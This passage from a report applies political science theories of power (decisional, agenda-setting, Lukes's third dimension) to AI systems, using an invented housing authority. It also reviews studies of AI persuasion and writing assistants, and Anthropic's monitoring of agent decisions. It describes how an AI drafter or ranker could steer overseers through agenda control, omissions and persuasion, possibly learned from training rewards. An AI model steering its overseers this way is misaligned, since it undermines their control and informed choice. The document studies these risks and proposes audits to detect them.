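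The word "leads" also means something different here than it would under Dahl's scoring. If a researcher decides that a question is worth studying and Claude does nearly all the work, the task is at AL4. Dahl's scoring in New Haven would have credited the researcher with initiating it. Claude would take over that role at AL5, where, as Mint describes it, the system identifies the problem and determines what needs doing. So even with the rise from 1% to 26%, people may still be choosing every project. Claude may also be making many of the smaller choices that decide how a project turns out, but the index doesn't measure how many.

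### What tracing decisions requires

Finding that out would require following individual decisions through the company's records, which outsiders can rarely do. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on the best access so far. METR was studying how much AI speeds up research, not who makes decisions, but tracing decisions would need the same kind of access. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR's researchers reviewed internal data and interviewed staff. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help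 other developers move faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full access would not have removed the uncertainty.

The number of decisions is another obstacle to tracing them. Mint reports that Anthropic's monitoring covered more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026. A second system reviews work after the fact and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a human. Dahl's team could interview the people behind a few dozen decisions. At Anthropic's scale, an AI system would have to do most of the tracing, which would again raise the problem of who rates the rater. Having people read a random sample of a few hundred decisions seems more practical than tracing them all.

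### Three answers for the housing authority

The positional measure for the invented authority is 57%, because people hold four of the seven seats on its board. It takes about a minute to calculate.

For the reputational measure, an outside researcher asks 20 people who know the authority well to name the three "people or systems" with the most influence over its rules. If the researcher asked only "who" has the most influence, few would think of the software. Of the 60 nominations, 51 (85%) go to people.

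For the decisional measure, the researcher goes through drafts and minutes for the 30 rules adopted last year. Nine began with a proposal from a person, and 21 first appeared in a text by the drafting system. The commissioners blocked three other rules that the system had proposed. Under Dahl's scoring, people had 12 of the 33 successes, or 36%.

| Method | What the researcher counts | People's share |
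| --- | --- | --- |
| Positional | Seats on the board | 57% |
| Reputational | Nominations by 20 informed people | 85% |
| Decisional | Successful proposals and vetoes | 36% |

The gap between 85% and 36% could mean that staff regard drafting as clerical work and haven't noticed how many rules start with the system's drafts. Or the trace may begin too late, as Domhoff thought Dahl's had. Suppose ten of the system's 21 drafts followed an email from a manager asking for a rule on that point. Crediting those ten to the manager raises people's share from 36% to 67% (22 of 33). The same 30 rules can give either result, so the authority has to fix the trace's starting point in advance and keep to it every year.

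A researcher might also find the opposite gap, where most interviewees name the AI system as the most powerful party but the trace shows people's proposals passing easily. The staff may overestimate the system because of what they have read about AI. But Friedrich's rule of anticipated reactions may also apply, and people may have stopped proposing rules that they expect the system to oppose. The researcher should then check whether the number of human proposals is falling, because the trace would show a high success rate even if only a few people still made proposals.

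Averaging the three percentages would hide all this, so it is better to record each one every year and ask why they diverge. If the share of seats stays at 57% for five years while the traced share falls from 67% to 36%, with the starting point unchanged, the trace is the better warning, because the seat count won't show a loss of influence until the board's membership changes.

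## Who decides what gets decided?

Tracing decisions works only for proposals that somebody made. At the invented housing authority, the researcher could follow 30 rules and three vetoes through drafts and minutes, but not a rule that a caseworker wanted and never proposed. The minutes would also omit other versions of a rule that the drafting system produced and discarded. Agenda control is power over which options or issues reach the people who decide. Someone with this power can get their way without winning a vote, or without one being held.

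### The second face of power

Bachrach and Baratz made this criticism of Dahl's New Haven study in "Two Faces of Power" (1962), which Baldwin describes as the most cited article that the *American Political Science Review* published between 1945 and 2005. They argued that an actor can use power not only to win disputes but also to limit public debate to questions that don't threaten the actor's interests. One of their examples is a professor who resolves to attack a university policy at the next faculty meeting but then says nothing, so the minutes contain no record of the objection. The professor may be afraid of seeming disloyal, expect nobody else to agree, or think that a committee would shelve the idea.

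Bachrach and Baratz borrowed the phrase "mobilisation of bias" from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider to describe how an organisation's values, customs and procedures make some conflicts easy to raise and others hard. A nondecision occurs when this bias keeps an issue or demand out of the place where it could be decided. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) distinguishes this from deciding not to act. For example, a board makes a decision if it votes to postpone a rule on rent arrears, but not if tenants never ask for the rule because everyone knows that the board doesn't discuss arrears.

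The 1963 article defines "power" more narrowly than this report does, requiring a conflict of values and compliance out of fear of a penalty. When people comply without realising it, Bachrach and Baratz call it manipulation, which they class as a kind of force because the person affected has no choice to make. An AI system that leaves an applicant off a shortlist threatens nobody, so they would class its effect on the caseworkers as manipulation. It still counts as power in this report because it changes the outcome.

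### Air pollution in two steel cities

*The un-politics of air pollution* (Crenson, 1971) looked for nondecisions by comparing places that had the same problem. Gary and East Chicago, neighbouring steel cities in Indiana, both had filthy air. East Chicago passed an ordinance to control it in 1949, but Gary did not pass one until 1962. Crenson attributed Gary's delay to its strong party organisation and to the dominance of a single company, U.S. Steel, which had built the city. East Chicago had several steel companies and no comparable party organisation when it acted.

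U.S. Steel did very little to cause the delay. It took no clear public position, and for years people in Gary didn't press the issue because of how they expected the company to react. One activist complained that its executives would agree that the pollution was terrible and then do nothing, and wished that there had been a fight. Other companies in the area seem to have been more direct. The Indiana Historical Bureau's *The Politics of Pollution in "The Region"* quotes Carl Weigand, a local air pollution official, who said in 1969 that a company sometimes only had to call a councilman and mention that it could move the plant. A researcher could in principle find out about a call like that, but U.S. Steel may never have made one in Gary.

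Crenson then used interviews with local leaders in 51 American cities to check whether the pattern held more widely. Where industry had a reputation for power, air pollution was less likely to have become a political issue, even among similarly polluted cities. Strong party organisations could have a similar effect, partly because clean air benefits everyone and gives a party little to hand out to particular supporters.

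The comparison with East Chicago is much better evidence than silence in Gary alone would be, because it gives some idea of what Gary might have done without one dominant company. But two cities can differ in many ways, and the larger comparison relies on reputations, which have all the weaknesses that critics found in Hunter's method. It is also unclear what people in Gary wanted. Lukes, who used the case in his 1974 book on power, repeatedly assumed that cleaner air would not have eliminated any jobs. Baldwin objects that this assumption "goes to the heart of the matter", since steelworkers might have preferred dirty air to unemployment. If they did, their silence was partly a choice, though one that U.S. Steel's position forced on them. The objection therefore bears more on whether the company acted against their interests than on whether it had influence.

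### Can anyone observe a non-event?

Two critics objected to studying nondecisions at all. Richard Merelman argued in 1968 that no evidence could count against the theory, because its supporters could take an elite's victory in a fight over an issue as proof of its power, and the absence of a fight as proof that it had suppressed the issue. Raymond Wolfinger objected in 1971 that any city leaves countless questions undecided, and that a researcher who picks out a few as suppressed is probably just applying a personal view of what the city should have discussed.

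Bachrach and Baratz had anticipated part of this. They conceded that a nondecision is invisible, but argued that researchers can observe both the grievance and the customs that keep people from raising it. Their evidence was a 1958 study of a small American town, which the study called Springdale. The town's school administrators kept quiet about serious grievances because they knew that rural values dominated the town, that it traditionally settled issues by unanimous vote, and that few of its leaders were professionals like themselves. In a later exchange with Merelman, Bachrach and Baratz accepted that if everybody in a community shared a belief, nobody could tell whether the consensus was genuine. The method therefore needs at least one unhappy person who is willing to tell an interviewer about the grievance.

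That seems to me a fair limit on the method and a good answer to Merelman, because a researcher who finds no grievance has to report that there was no nondecision. Wolfinger's objection is harder to answer. The Springdale administrators may have been right that they would lose. If so, their silence changed nothing, and they had no influence because most of the town disagreed with them.

The housing authority could test this directly by having an outsider ask the caseworkers each year which rules they wanted but never proposed, and why. Suppose they list 14 rules, the outsider puts these to the commissioners in a private ballot without saying whose ideas they were, and a majority supports five. The caseworkers were right that the board would reject the other nine. The five with majority support are nondecisions that made a difference, and the test identifies them without anyone having to guess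 what the board should have discussed. If the caseworkers explain that the drafting system always rewrites their proposals until nothing is left of them, the authority also learns that the bias is in the drafting system.

### Controlling the order of votes

Meanwhile, economists and mathematically minded political scientists were working out how much agenda control is worth when everyone's preferences are known. Suppose that the seven members of the housing board have to choose between family flats, single-room flats and a building with a mixture of both, and rank them as follows:

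| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three | Family | Mixed | Single-room |
| Two | Mixed | Single-room | Family |
| Two | Single-room | Family | Mixed |

Family flats beat the mixed building by 5 votes to 2, the mixed building beats single-room flats by 5 to 2, and single-room flats beat family flats by 4 to 3. Every option loses to one of the others. If the chair puts two options to the vote and then matches the winner against the third, the third always wins. A chair who knows the rankings can therefore get any of the three results by saving that option for the second vote.

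Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that this problem can be far more general. Suppose options vary along two or more dimensions, such as the size of flats and the rent, and no option beats all the others. Then majority preference typically cycles through all the possible options. If members vote each time for whichever of the two options they prefer, somebody who controls the sequence of votes can lead the group from any starting point to any outcome, including one that every member likes less than the starting point.

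This is too strong as a description of real committees. Reaching a distant outcome may take a long series of votes, and members might well notice where the votes were leading. The setter also has to know what everyone wants. When options lie on a single scale and each member prefers whatever is closest to their own ideal, there are no cycles, because the median member's favourite beats every other option.

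Levine and Plott (1977), in *Agenda Influence and its Implications*, tested whether an agenda could control an actual group. They belonged to a large flying club that was about to vote on which aircraft to have in its fleet, and they had their own preferences. They used what they knew of the other members' preferences to help design a series of questions, each of which would eliminate some possible fleets. The club chose the kind of fleet Levine and Plott wanted. They then ran laboratory experiments in which participants' payments depended on the group's choice, so they knew what each participant preferred. The agenda also had a large effect on what these groups chose.

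An agenda like this can even defeat an option that would win every one-to-one vote. In the table above, suppose the last two members move the mixed building up to second place, so that it would beat family flats by 4 to 3 and single-room flats by 5 to 2. The chair first asks, "Do we want one kind of flat or a mixture?" Five of the seven members like one kind of flat best, so they vote against the mixture, and single-room flats then beat family flats by 4 to 3. If the chair had first asked whether to build any family flats, the mixed building would have survived that vote and won the next one.

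This example assumes that members vote for whichever group of options contains their favourite. Levine and Plott's model also allowed for people who vote to avoid their least favourite option, or who judge each group by its average. Cohen, Levine and Plott (1978) redesigned the experiment to encourage discussion and still found the agenda to be a predominant factor in the outcome. However, Plott and Levine (1978) wrote in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* that this kind of control works "within a range of circumstances" whose boundaries nobody yet knew. Later experiments by Catherine Eckel and Charles Holt (1989) suggest that repetition sets one of those boundaries. Their participants hardly ever voted strategically at first, but some learned to when the same group faced the same agenda repeatedly. A housing board might therefore learn to vote strategically on its weekly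 business, but probably not on a choice it makes once in ten years.

### A single take-it-or-leave-it proposal

Whoever writes the only proposal has a simpler kind of control, which Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal described in 1978 in what became known as the setter model. One party makes a proposal, the voters accept or reject it, and rejection leaves the status quo in place. A school board is in a similar position when it puts a budget to local voters and a "no" would mean falling back on a much smaller sum.

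Suppose the housing authority currently reserves 20% of its flats for emergencies. The median commissioner wants 50%. The drafting system writes the only proposal, and its training or instructions favour 90%. Each commissioner prefers whichever of two figures is closer to their own ideal.

The median commissioner wants 50%, so the status quo of 20% is 30 points too low and a proposal of 80% is 30 points too high. That commissioner finds the two equally good and would prefer anything slightly below 80% to the status quo. The three commissioners who want more than 50% also prefer 80% to 20%. The drafter can therefore get 80% (or 79%, to be sure) passed by 4 votes to 3, although a majority would have preferred something much closer to 50%.

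In general, if the status quo is s and the median member wants m, with s below m, the board will accept anything up to 2m − s. The drafter proposes that figure or its own ideal, whichever is lower. The result depends heavily on how bad the status quo is:

| Status quo | Highest figure the board accepts | Result if the drafter wants 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 90% | 90% |
| 20% | 80% | 80% |
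| 30% | 70% | 70% |
| 40% | 60% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

So the drafter has most power when the board is most desperate for change, and none when the board is already content.

The minutes would show only that the board approved a proposal. Bachrach and Baratz point out that a president who submits only bills that Congress will like can hardly claim power over Congress just because they all pass. They are right that a high pass rate doesn't establish power, but in the setter model a drafter can tailor every proposal to what the voters will accept and still move the outcome 30 points. The authority can detect this by having each commissioner write down a preferred figure before seeing the draft. If the approved figure is regularly far from the median of these figures, and the gap is largest where the old rule was worst, the drafter is probably using its position in this way. A persuasive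 drafter could also produce a gap, but there would be less reason to expect that gap to depend on the old rule.

The model assumes that nobody can amend the proposal. If a commissioner could move to replace 80% with 50%, the amendment would pass with the votes of the median commissioner and the three who want less. So the right to amend would change the outcome by 30 percentage points here, but only if somebody has the time and knowledge to write the alternative. Board members who are used to receiving finished text from an AI system could lose the ability to write amendments even though they still have the right to propose them.

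The drafting system doesn't have to plan any of this. If the supplier trained it only on whether boards approved its drafts, it would probably learn to propose something close to 50%. If the training also rewarded a high share of emergency places, drafts closest to 80% would score best, and the system could learn to write them without anyone intending it.

### Shortlists, summaries and rankings

In RAND's interview, Boudreaux also uses "agenda control" for AI systems that shape which options people see. At the housing authority, an AI system can remove options with a shortlist, order them with a ranking, change how they look with a summary, or reduce them to one with a draft.

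Experimental evidence indicates that order and presentation matter. In *The Search Engine Manipulation Effect* (2015), Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson gave undecided voters search results that favoured one candidate. The order of the results could shift their preferences by 20% or more, and many participants didn't notice the bias. The experiments predate today's language models, but a ranked list of applicants works in much the same way.

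In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose job candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations that favoured certain racial groups. Participants chose candidates from the favoured group up to 90% of the time. They could still see the candidates the AI had passed over, which a real shortlist would have hidden. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) reports that people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a language model's summary of a review than after reading the review itself. None of the participants in either study were officials deciding cases they would have to answer for, so the effects may differ in size in a housing office.

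The authority can measure the effect of order by showing half of the caseworkers the shortlist in the system's order and the other half the same shortlist in random order. If they approve the system's top applicant 60% of the time in the first group and 45% in the second, the top position has an M of 0.15 on Dahl's measure. The authority can test the effect of summaries in the same way, by giving half of the caseworkers the original file instead.

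### Auditing what the system left out

Omissions need a different test, because people can't overrule a recommendation about a file they never open. Suppose the system marks 50 of each week's 400 applications as urgent, and caseworkers have time to read only those. They might often overrule the system on those 50 and still have no influence over the other 350.

To audit the omissions, the authority has to keep the full list. Someone who doesn't work for the supplier makes up bundles of 40 files, five drawn at random from those the system marked as urgent and 35 from those it didn't, the same proportions as in the real list. A caseworker who doesn't know which files are which reads the bundle and picks the five most urgent. Without the limit of five, a caseworker could call half of the bundle urgent and make any shortlist look bad.

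Over a year, caseworkers go through 20 bundles and make 100 picks. If 40 of those picks were not on the system's shortlist, then caseworkers would have given about 40% of the places to somebody else. In a typical week, they would have put about 20 of the 350 people on the list, give or take about five.

Some of that is ordinary disagreement between people. If a second caseworker reviews the same bundles and differs from the first on 25 of the 100 picks, only about 15 of the 40 can confidently be attributed to the system. The pattern of omissions may be more informative than the number. If 30 of the 40 omitted applicants are single men, and the two caseworkers' disagreements show no such pattern, the system is probably applying a criterion that the caseworkers don't share.

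The caseworkers must read the original files for this to work. If they read the system's summaries, and those leave out that an applicant is sleeping in a car, they will repeat the system's mistake and the audit will find no error. The authority must also draw the sample after the system has produced its list, so that the system can't treat the audited files differently.

The same method works for drafts if the system produces several versions and submits one. The authority keeps them all, and the commissioners choose among them in private. If the logged versions reserve 50%, 65% and 80% of flats for emergencies, the system submitted the 80% version, and the median commissioner picks the 50% version, the authority has found the setter's 30 points without a model.

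### Options that nobody generated

The audit cannot estimate what was never on the list. If the drafting system writes only one version of each rule, there is nothing to sample. Even if it writes several, none may suggest letting tenants swap flats, an idea the commissioners would have welcomed. Some people may also be missing from the 400 applications. If people hear that the system always puts single men at the bottom, some single men will stop applying, and the audit may then find fewer wrongly omitted applicants because the problem has got worse.

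As a partial remedy, a few caseworkers and tenants could each write down two or three options before the system drafts a rule. The authority could also ask for options from another supplier's model, or from advice centres whose clients have given up on applying. If the commissioners often prefer these options to anything the system offered, the system has been narrowing the board's choices. But the result cannot be expressed as a percentage of all missing options, because nobody knows how many there are. Wolfinger's objection also applies in full, since somebody has to decide which of the countless possible rules are worth asking about.

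Crenson's approach is probably the best supplement. The authority can list the rules that similar housing authorities have considered in the last five years and check which of them never came up before its own board. The comparison works only if the authorities' agendas differ. Gary's silence stood out because East Chicago, next door, had acted. If all the housing authorities in a country used the same drafting model, they could all overlook the same option, and comparing them would not reveal it.

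## What if the system has shaped what people want?

Override rates, blind tests and audits of omissions all compare outcomes with what people want, so they stop working if the AI system has changed what people want. Suppose the caseworkers at the invented housing authority disagreed with the system on 200 of 1,000 cases when they first took the blind test, and on only 20 three years later. The supplier may have improved the system, or the caseworkers may have absorbed its priorities from reading its rankings. The logs look the same either way. An outsider who asks the caseworkers about rules they never dared to propose will find few, because they no longer want different rules.

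### Lukes's third dimension

Lukes described this kind of power in *Power: A Radical View* (1974) and called it the third dimension. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Dahl's method needs an open disagreement, and Bachrach and Baratz's needs at least a grievance.
2. An actor can also get its way by preventing the grievance itself, for example by controlling what people learn about their situation or what they regard as normal.
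3. If this works, people accept the outcome, and no interviewer will find a complaint.
4. Agreement therefore doesn't show that nobody used power. One has to ask what people would have wanted without the influence.

Lukes called the answer to that last question their real interests. He called the clash between these interests and those of the powerful "latent conflict", according to *Lukes on power*, a blog post that quotes the book at length. The people on the losing side may not know the conflict exists. Lukes insisted that claims about it rest on hypotheses that evidence can support or refute.

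In 1974 Lukes defined power as affecting people in a way contrary to their interests. To apply that definition to contented people, he needed a standard other than what they said they wanted, so he used the concept of real interests. He also needed the concept because parents, teachers and newspapers shape people's wants all the time, and he didn't want to call all of it domination.

### Quiet in an Appalachian valley

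John Gaventa, who had studied with Lukes at Oxford, made the best-known attempt to observe the third dimension. His *Power and Powerlessness* (1980) is about the Clear Fork Valley, a coal-mining area on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee. Starting in the late 1880s, a British-owned company called the American Association had acquired most of the land there. Most of the valley's people were poor despite its rich coal deposits, yet they seldom challenged the company, and Gaventa wanted to explain this quiescence.

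Gaventa could not simply ask people about grievances they might not have, so he relied largely on history. He described how the valley's developers had presented industry as progress and mountain life as backward. He then looked at times when residents challenged those in power, or might have. Miners in the region rebelled in the early 1930s, and local leaders attacked their radical union as communist and godless. In 1969, when a reformer challenged the leaders of the miners' main union over corruption, miners in the local district largely stayed loyal to those leaders. In the 1970s, residents worked with outside organisers, learned who owned the land and how little tax the owners paid, and began to make demands. He took this as evidence that the earlier silence had not been consent.

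*Lukes on power* objects that Lukes wrote very little about how power over wants works. Gaventa did offer a mechanism, in which people who lose again and again stop trying and may then come to see their situation as natural. Something similar could happen to caseworkers if managers reversed their first 50 overrides.

However, the company also controlled jobs and housing, so people may have known what they wanted and kept quiet out of fear. James Scott made a general version of this objection in *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), arguing that people who defer in public often criticise the powerful in private. Gaventa seems to have strong evidence that people kept quiet because they thought they could not win. His evidence that anyone had changed what they wanted is weaker.

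### Who decides what people really want?

The most common objection to the concept of real interests is that researchers can use it to attribute their own preferences to other people. For example, a researcher who thinks single men deserve more flats will be tempted to conclude that any caseworker who disagrees has been misled by the system.

False consciousness is the older Marxist term for beliefs that keep people from seeing their own interests. The idea also contains a paradox, because it discounts what people say they want on the grounds that power may have formed it. If a resident of the valley talks to an organiser and later says that the company had fooled her, the organiser may have formed that view too. It is hard to see why her word should count after the organiser's visit but not before. The same doubt applies to the researcher's views, since the researcher also grew up under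 other people's influence.

Another problem is that people have several interests at once, such as the clean air and the jobs at stake in Crenson's pollution study. Baldwin complains that Lukes's book hardly mentions costs, although economists study how people choose between competing ends. Knowing that someone would prefer clean air, other things being equal, doesn't tell us what they would give up for it.

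According to Baldwin, Lukes conceded in the second edition of 2005 that domination is only one kind of power and that power can benefit those subject to it, as with seat belts, teaching and parenting. He also called his earlier treatment inadequate because it assumed that people have "unitary interests", when their interests are multiple and can conflict. He still held that power must by definition serve the interests of those who have it. Baldwin finds this odd too, since it makes it hard to analyse Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, or parents who bankrupt themselves to send their children to college.

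Baldwin prefers Dahl's solution, which is to define power and interests separately. We can still say everything we want about how the two are related. This seems right, and it makes the problem much easier to manage with AI systems. Whether a system has changed what caseworkers want is a question about cause and effect, and the authority can measure it even if its staff never agree on whether the change was bad for the caseworkers.

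### Three tests for real interests

Researchers have proposed three main ways to find out what people would want without a particular influence, and each depends on assumptions that may be false.

**One test is to see what people choose when the influence lapses.** Lukes took this idea from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, who contrasted normal times with the rare moments when subordinate people act on their own conception of the world. The test works only if people's earlier wants return once the influence ends. If the influence changed them permanently, their choices stay the same when it lapses, and the researcher wrongly concludes that it had no effect. The test also fails if a new influence arrives in the meantime, and it is doubtful that the Clear Fork Valley was free of new influences.

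**One test is to tell people how their want arose and ask if they still endorse it.** In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Bernard Williams discussed a test of this kind, based on whether people would give up a belief if they properly understood how they had come to hold it. Asking people respects their judgement more than the other tests do. But it works only if they can judge the explanation without relying on the wants in question, and if whoever explains it isn't also trying to persuade them. People may also drop a sensible view merely because they dislike where it came from.

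Gaventa also suggested comparing people who were exposed to a system with similar people who never were. This assumes that the groups are otherwise alike, which is rarely true of two valleys or two cities. It also requires an unexposed group, which may not exist if the same model is used everywhere.

The tests show what people want under a different mix of influences, not what they would want if nobody had influenced them. That is enough to estimate how much a particular AI system has changed people's wants, but not to say which set of wants is the real one.

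### Writing assistants that take sides

Researchers can control people's exposure to an AI system and assign it at random, which Gaventa could not do. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, had 1,506 people write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others saw suggested continuations from GPT-3, now a very old model, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one side.

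People with an assistant were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue the assistant's side in a given sentence. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had worked with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, against 35% of the unaided group. The assistants shifted attitudes by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations, which is usually considered small. Only 10% of people whose own view the assistant supported thought its suggestions were unbalanced, and even among those whose view it contradicted, only 30% did.

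The researchers did not ask people for their opinion beforehand, to avoid committing them to a position. They asked at the end what people had thought before the task, and found that the assistant had shifted these answers too, by 14% of a standard deviation. So auditors can't find out what the authority's caseworkers used to want by asking them to remember.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study of the same kind, with 2,582 people in two preregistered experiments. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that attitudes shifted by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, including among people who accepted none of the suggestions. According to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues;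 Synthetic Sources?*, the shift was larger than when people read similar suggestions as static text. Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that the team had warned people about the bias before or after the task and "nothing helped".

*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests a reason. People who write with AI suggestions spend less time retrieving ideas from memory and more time evaluating and elaborating on what the system offers. Similarly, a commissioner who edits the drafting system's text might never recall what she would otherwise have written.

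### How long does persuasion last?

Both writing studies measured attitudes shortly after the task. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, followed up with participants months later. It reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 text conversations. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic.

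The AI models beat every kind of human persuader. They moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity, and AI raised about 15 pence more per person than professional fundraisers did.

In September 2026, the researchers contacted everybody again. Of those who had discussed policies, 2,782 rated the same proposals a second time, after a median of ten months:

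| | Just after the conversation | At the follow-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's effect on attitudes (points out of 100) | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| Human persuaders' effect on attitudes | 7.3 | 0.4, not distinguishable from zero |
| AI's lead over fundraisers (pence out of £1) | 14.7 | 1.4, not distinguishable from zero |

By the follow-up, about six-sevenths of AI's effect on attitudes had disappeared. The follow-up was not preregistered, but it is clear that one conversation of about 14 minutes can change an answer a lot that day, with only a little of the change remaining by the following year.

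This is only partly reassuring, because a caseworker reads the system's recommendations every working day rather than having a single conversation with it. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it. Their data also indicate that AI persuades mainly through the number of claims it makes. The models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against AI. A ranking system that attaches 300 words of reasons to every file could therefore influence caseworkers much more than one that attaches only a score.

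Changing someone's answer to one question is also different from changing what they want. If a caseworker has come to care less about single men, her decisions should show it even in cases the system never discussed with her, and even when the system is switched off. Two laboratory studies come closer to testing this, although they deal with judgements of fact. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people sorted simulated medical images with help from a biased AI, and kept making its errors after it stopped advising them. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether an array of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer on about 33% of the trials where the AI disagreed, and over time their own judgements became more biased too. A blind test in which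 caseworkers write down a decision just before they see the recommendation may therefore miss some of the system's influence, because hundreds of earlier recommendations may already have affected what they write.

### What 1.5 million conversations can show

Experiments show how AI can change people's views, but not how often it does so in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?*, a study by Anthropic and outside researchers, used a Claude model to classify about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation might distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's value judgements, or lead the user to act against their own values. Replacing the user's value judgements is closest to Lukes's concern. A severe case would be a user who systematically hands moral questions to the AI and says "I only trust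 your ethical guidance".

Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, and the other two appeared in 0.01% to 0.1%. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those on software development. A separate sample of conversations that users had rated showed an increase between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not say why, though the kinds of people who leave ratings may have changed.

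The study also looked for signs of actual change, not only the potential for it. It found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but no signs of distorted value judgements.

That zero is nearly uninformative. The classifier looked for users who expressed regret or recognised the problem in the same conversation, as some did after sending messages that the AI had written ("it wasn't me"). This is a version of Williams's test, applied only to people who volunteer an answer. It would miss anyone whose values had changed over six months of conversations and who was happy with the new ones. The study could not follow users from one conversation to the next. It also found that users rated conversations with disempowerment potential more favourably than average, so satisfaction scores won't reveal the problem either.

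### A period without the system

The housing authority is in a better position than Anthropic, because it can follow the same people over time and can take the system away from some of them. Suppose it has 40 caseworkers who have used the ranking system for three years. The authority picks 20 at random to work without the system for three months, and cuts their caseload so that they aren't more rushed than the others, since extra pressure might change their priorities by itself.

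Before and after the three months, all 40 read 30 pairs of closed files and say which household in each pair should get a flat first. An outsider has chosen pairs in which the system prefers a family that has waited a long time to a single person in more immediate danger. The caseworkers don't see the system's ranking, and they get different pairs the second time so that they can't repeat their earlier answers. The results might look like this:

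| Caseworkers | Chose the family before | Chose the family after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worked without the system | 70% | 58% |
| Kept using the system | 70% | 69% |

The first group's stated priorities shifted by 12 points and the second group's by 1, so working without the system changed them by about 11 points. With only 20 people in each group, the margin of error might be about 6 points either way, but the result would still be hard to dismiss as chance. The system had been keeping the caseworkers' priorities some distance from where they would settle without it.

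If neither group had moved, the system may never have affected what caseworkers want, may have changed it permanently, or may have learned its priorities from them. To tell these apart, the authority needs a record of caseworkers' choices from before the system arrived. If the same caseworkers had chosen the family in only 45% of similar pairs three years earlier, something shifted their choices by 25 percentage points, though it could have been a change in the law or a new manager. An authority that hasn't yet installed a system should therefore run the exercise now, because nobody will be able to reconstruct the answers later.

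For another comparison, the authority can randomly assign half of its new staff to work without the system for their first six months. If this group chooses the family in 50% of pairs and the group that started with the system chooses it in 65%, the system is shaping priorities from the beginning. Both comparisons probably understate the system's influence, because caseworkers who have never seen a ranking can still pick up its priorities from colleagues.

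None of this shows that the caseworkers' earlier priorities were better. To help judge that, the authority could explain where the system's preference came from. Perhaps the supplier trained it to favour tenancies that last, because broken tenancies cost the city money. Some caseworkers may reply that lasting tenancies are a good reason to put families first, and be glad to have learned it. Others may say they had thought they were being fair to people who had waited, and that saving the city money was never their aim. Only the second group has grounds to complain, although the system influenced both.

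## Is power what people do or what they could do?

An experiment can take the ranking system away from 20 caseworkers for three months, but switching it off for good is up to the board of the invented housing authority. The board hasn't done so in the three years since the system arrived. The commissioners may be happy with the system, they may want to get rid of it but fear the backlog, or the authority may no longer be able to work without it. The board's minutes fit all three explanations equally well because they record what the board did, not what it could have done.

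### Unused power and lucky outcomes

The philosopher Anthony Kenny described the mistake of equating a power with its use in *Will, Freedom and Power* (1975). Peter Morriss applied the point to political science in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987, second edition 2002), and it became known as the exercise fallacy. Parietti (2015), in *On the Concept of Power*, links it to Bachrach and Baratz's criticism that Dahl's definition detects power only when somebody visibly uses it. (The reverse mistake is to equate power with the resources behind it.)

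Morriss also separated ability, which is what people could do under suitable conditions, from "ableness", which is what they can do in their actual circumstances. A pianist on a train has the ability to play but not the ableness. The political scientist Keith Dowding considers this distinction important for measuring people's capabilities. The caseworkers, for example, may remember how to rank applications by hand but lack the time, because the authority cut staff when the system arrived. Hiring could restore their ableness within months. Recovery would take longer if they have forgotten how to do the ranking, so the authority should record ability and ableness separately.

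Alvin Goldman offered a more exact test in *Toward a theory of social power* (1972). In its simplest form, the test is whether an outcome would occur if a person wanted it and would not occur if they wanted the opposite. If both are true, the person has power over the issue. Someone who wants the sun to rise meets only the first condition, because it would rise anyway. The test also avoids the circularity that Parietti finds in most definitions of power, which refer to what a person "can" get done, when "can" just means "has the power to".

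A test based on what people would do if they wanted to also has a weakness, because something may prevent them from wanting to. In 1968 the philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined a man who would take a red sweet if he chose to, but whose horror of blood prevents him from choosing it. Similarly, the board might be able to carry out a vote against the ranking system, but years of reading the system's reports may have made such a vote unthinkable.

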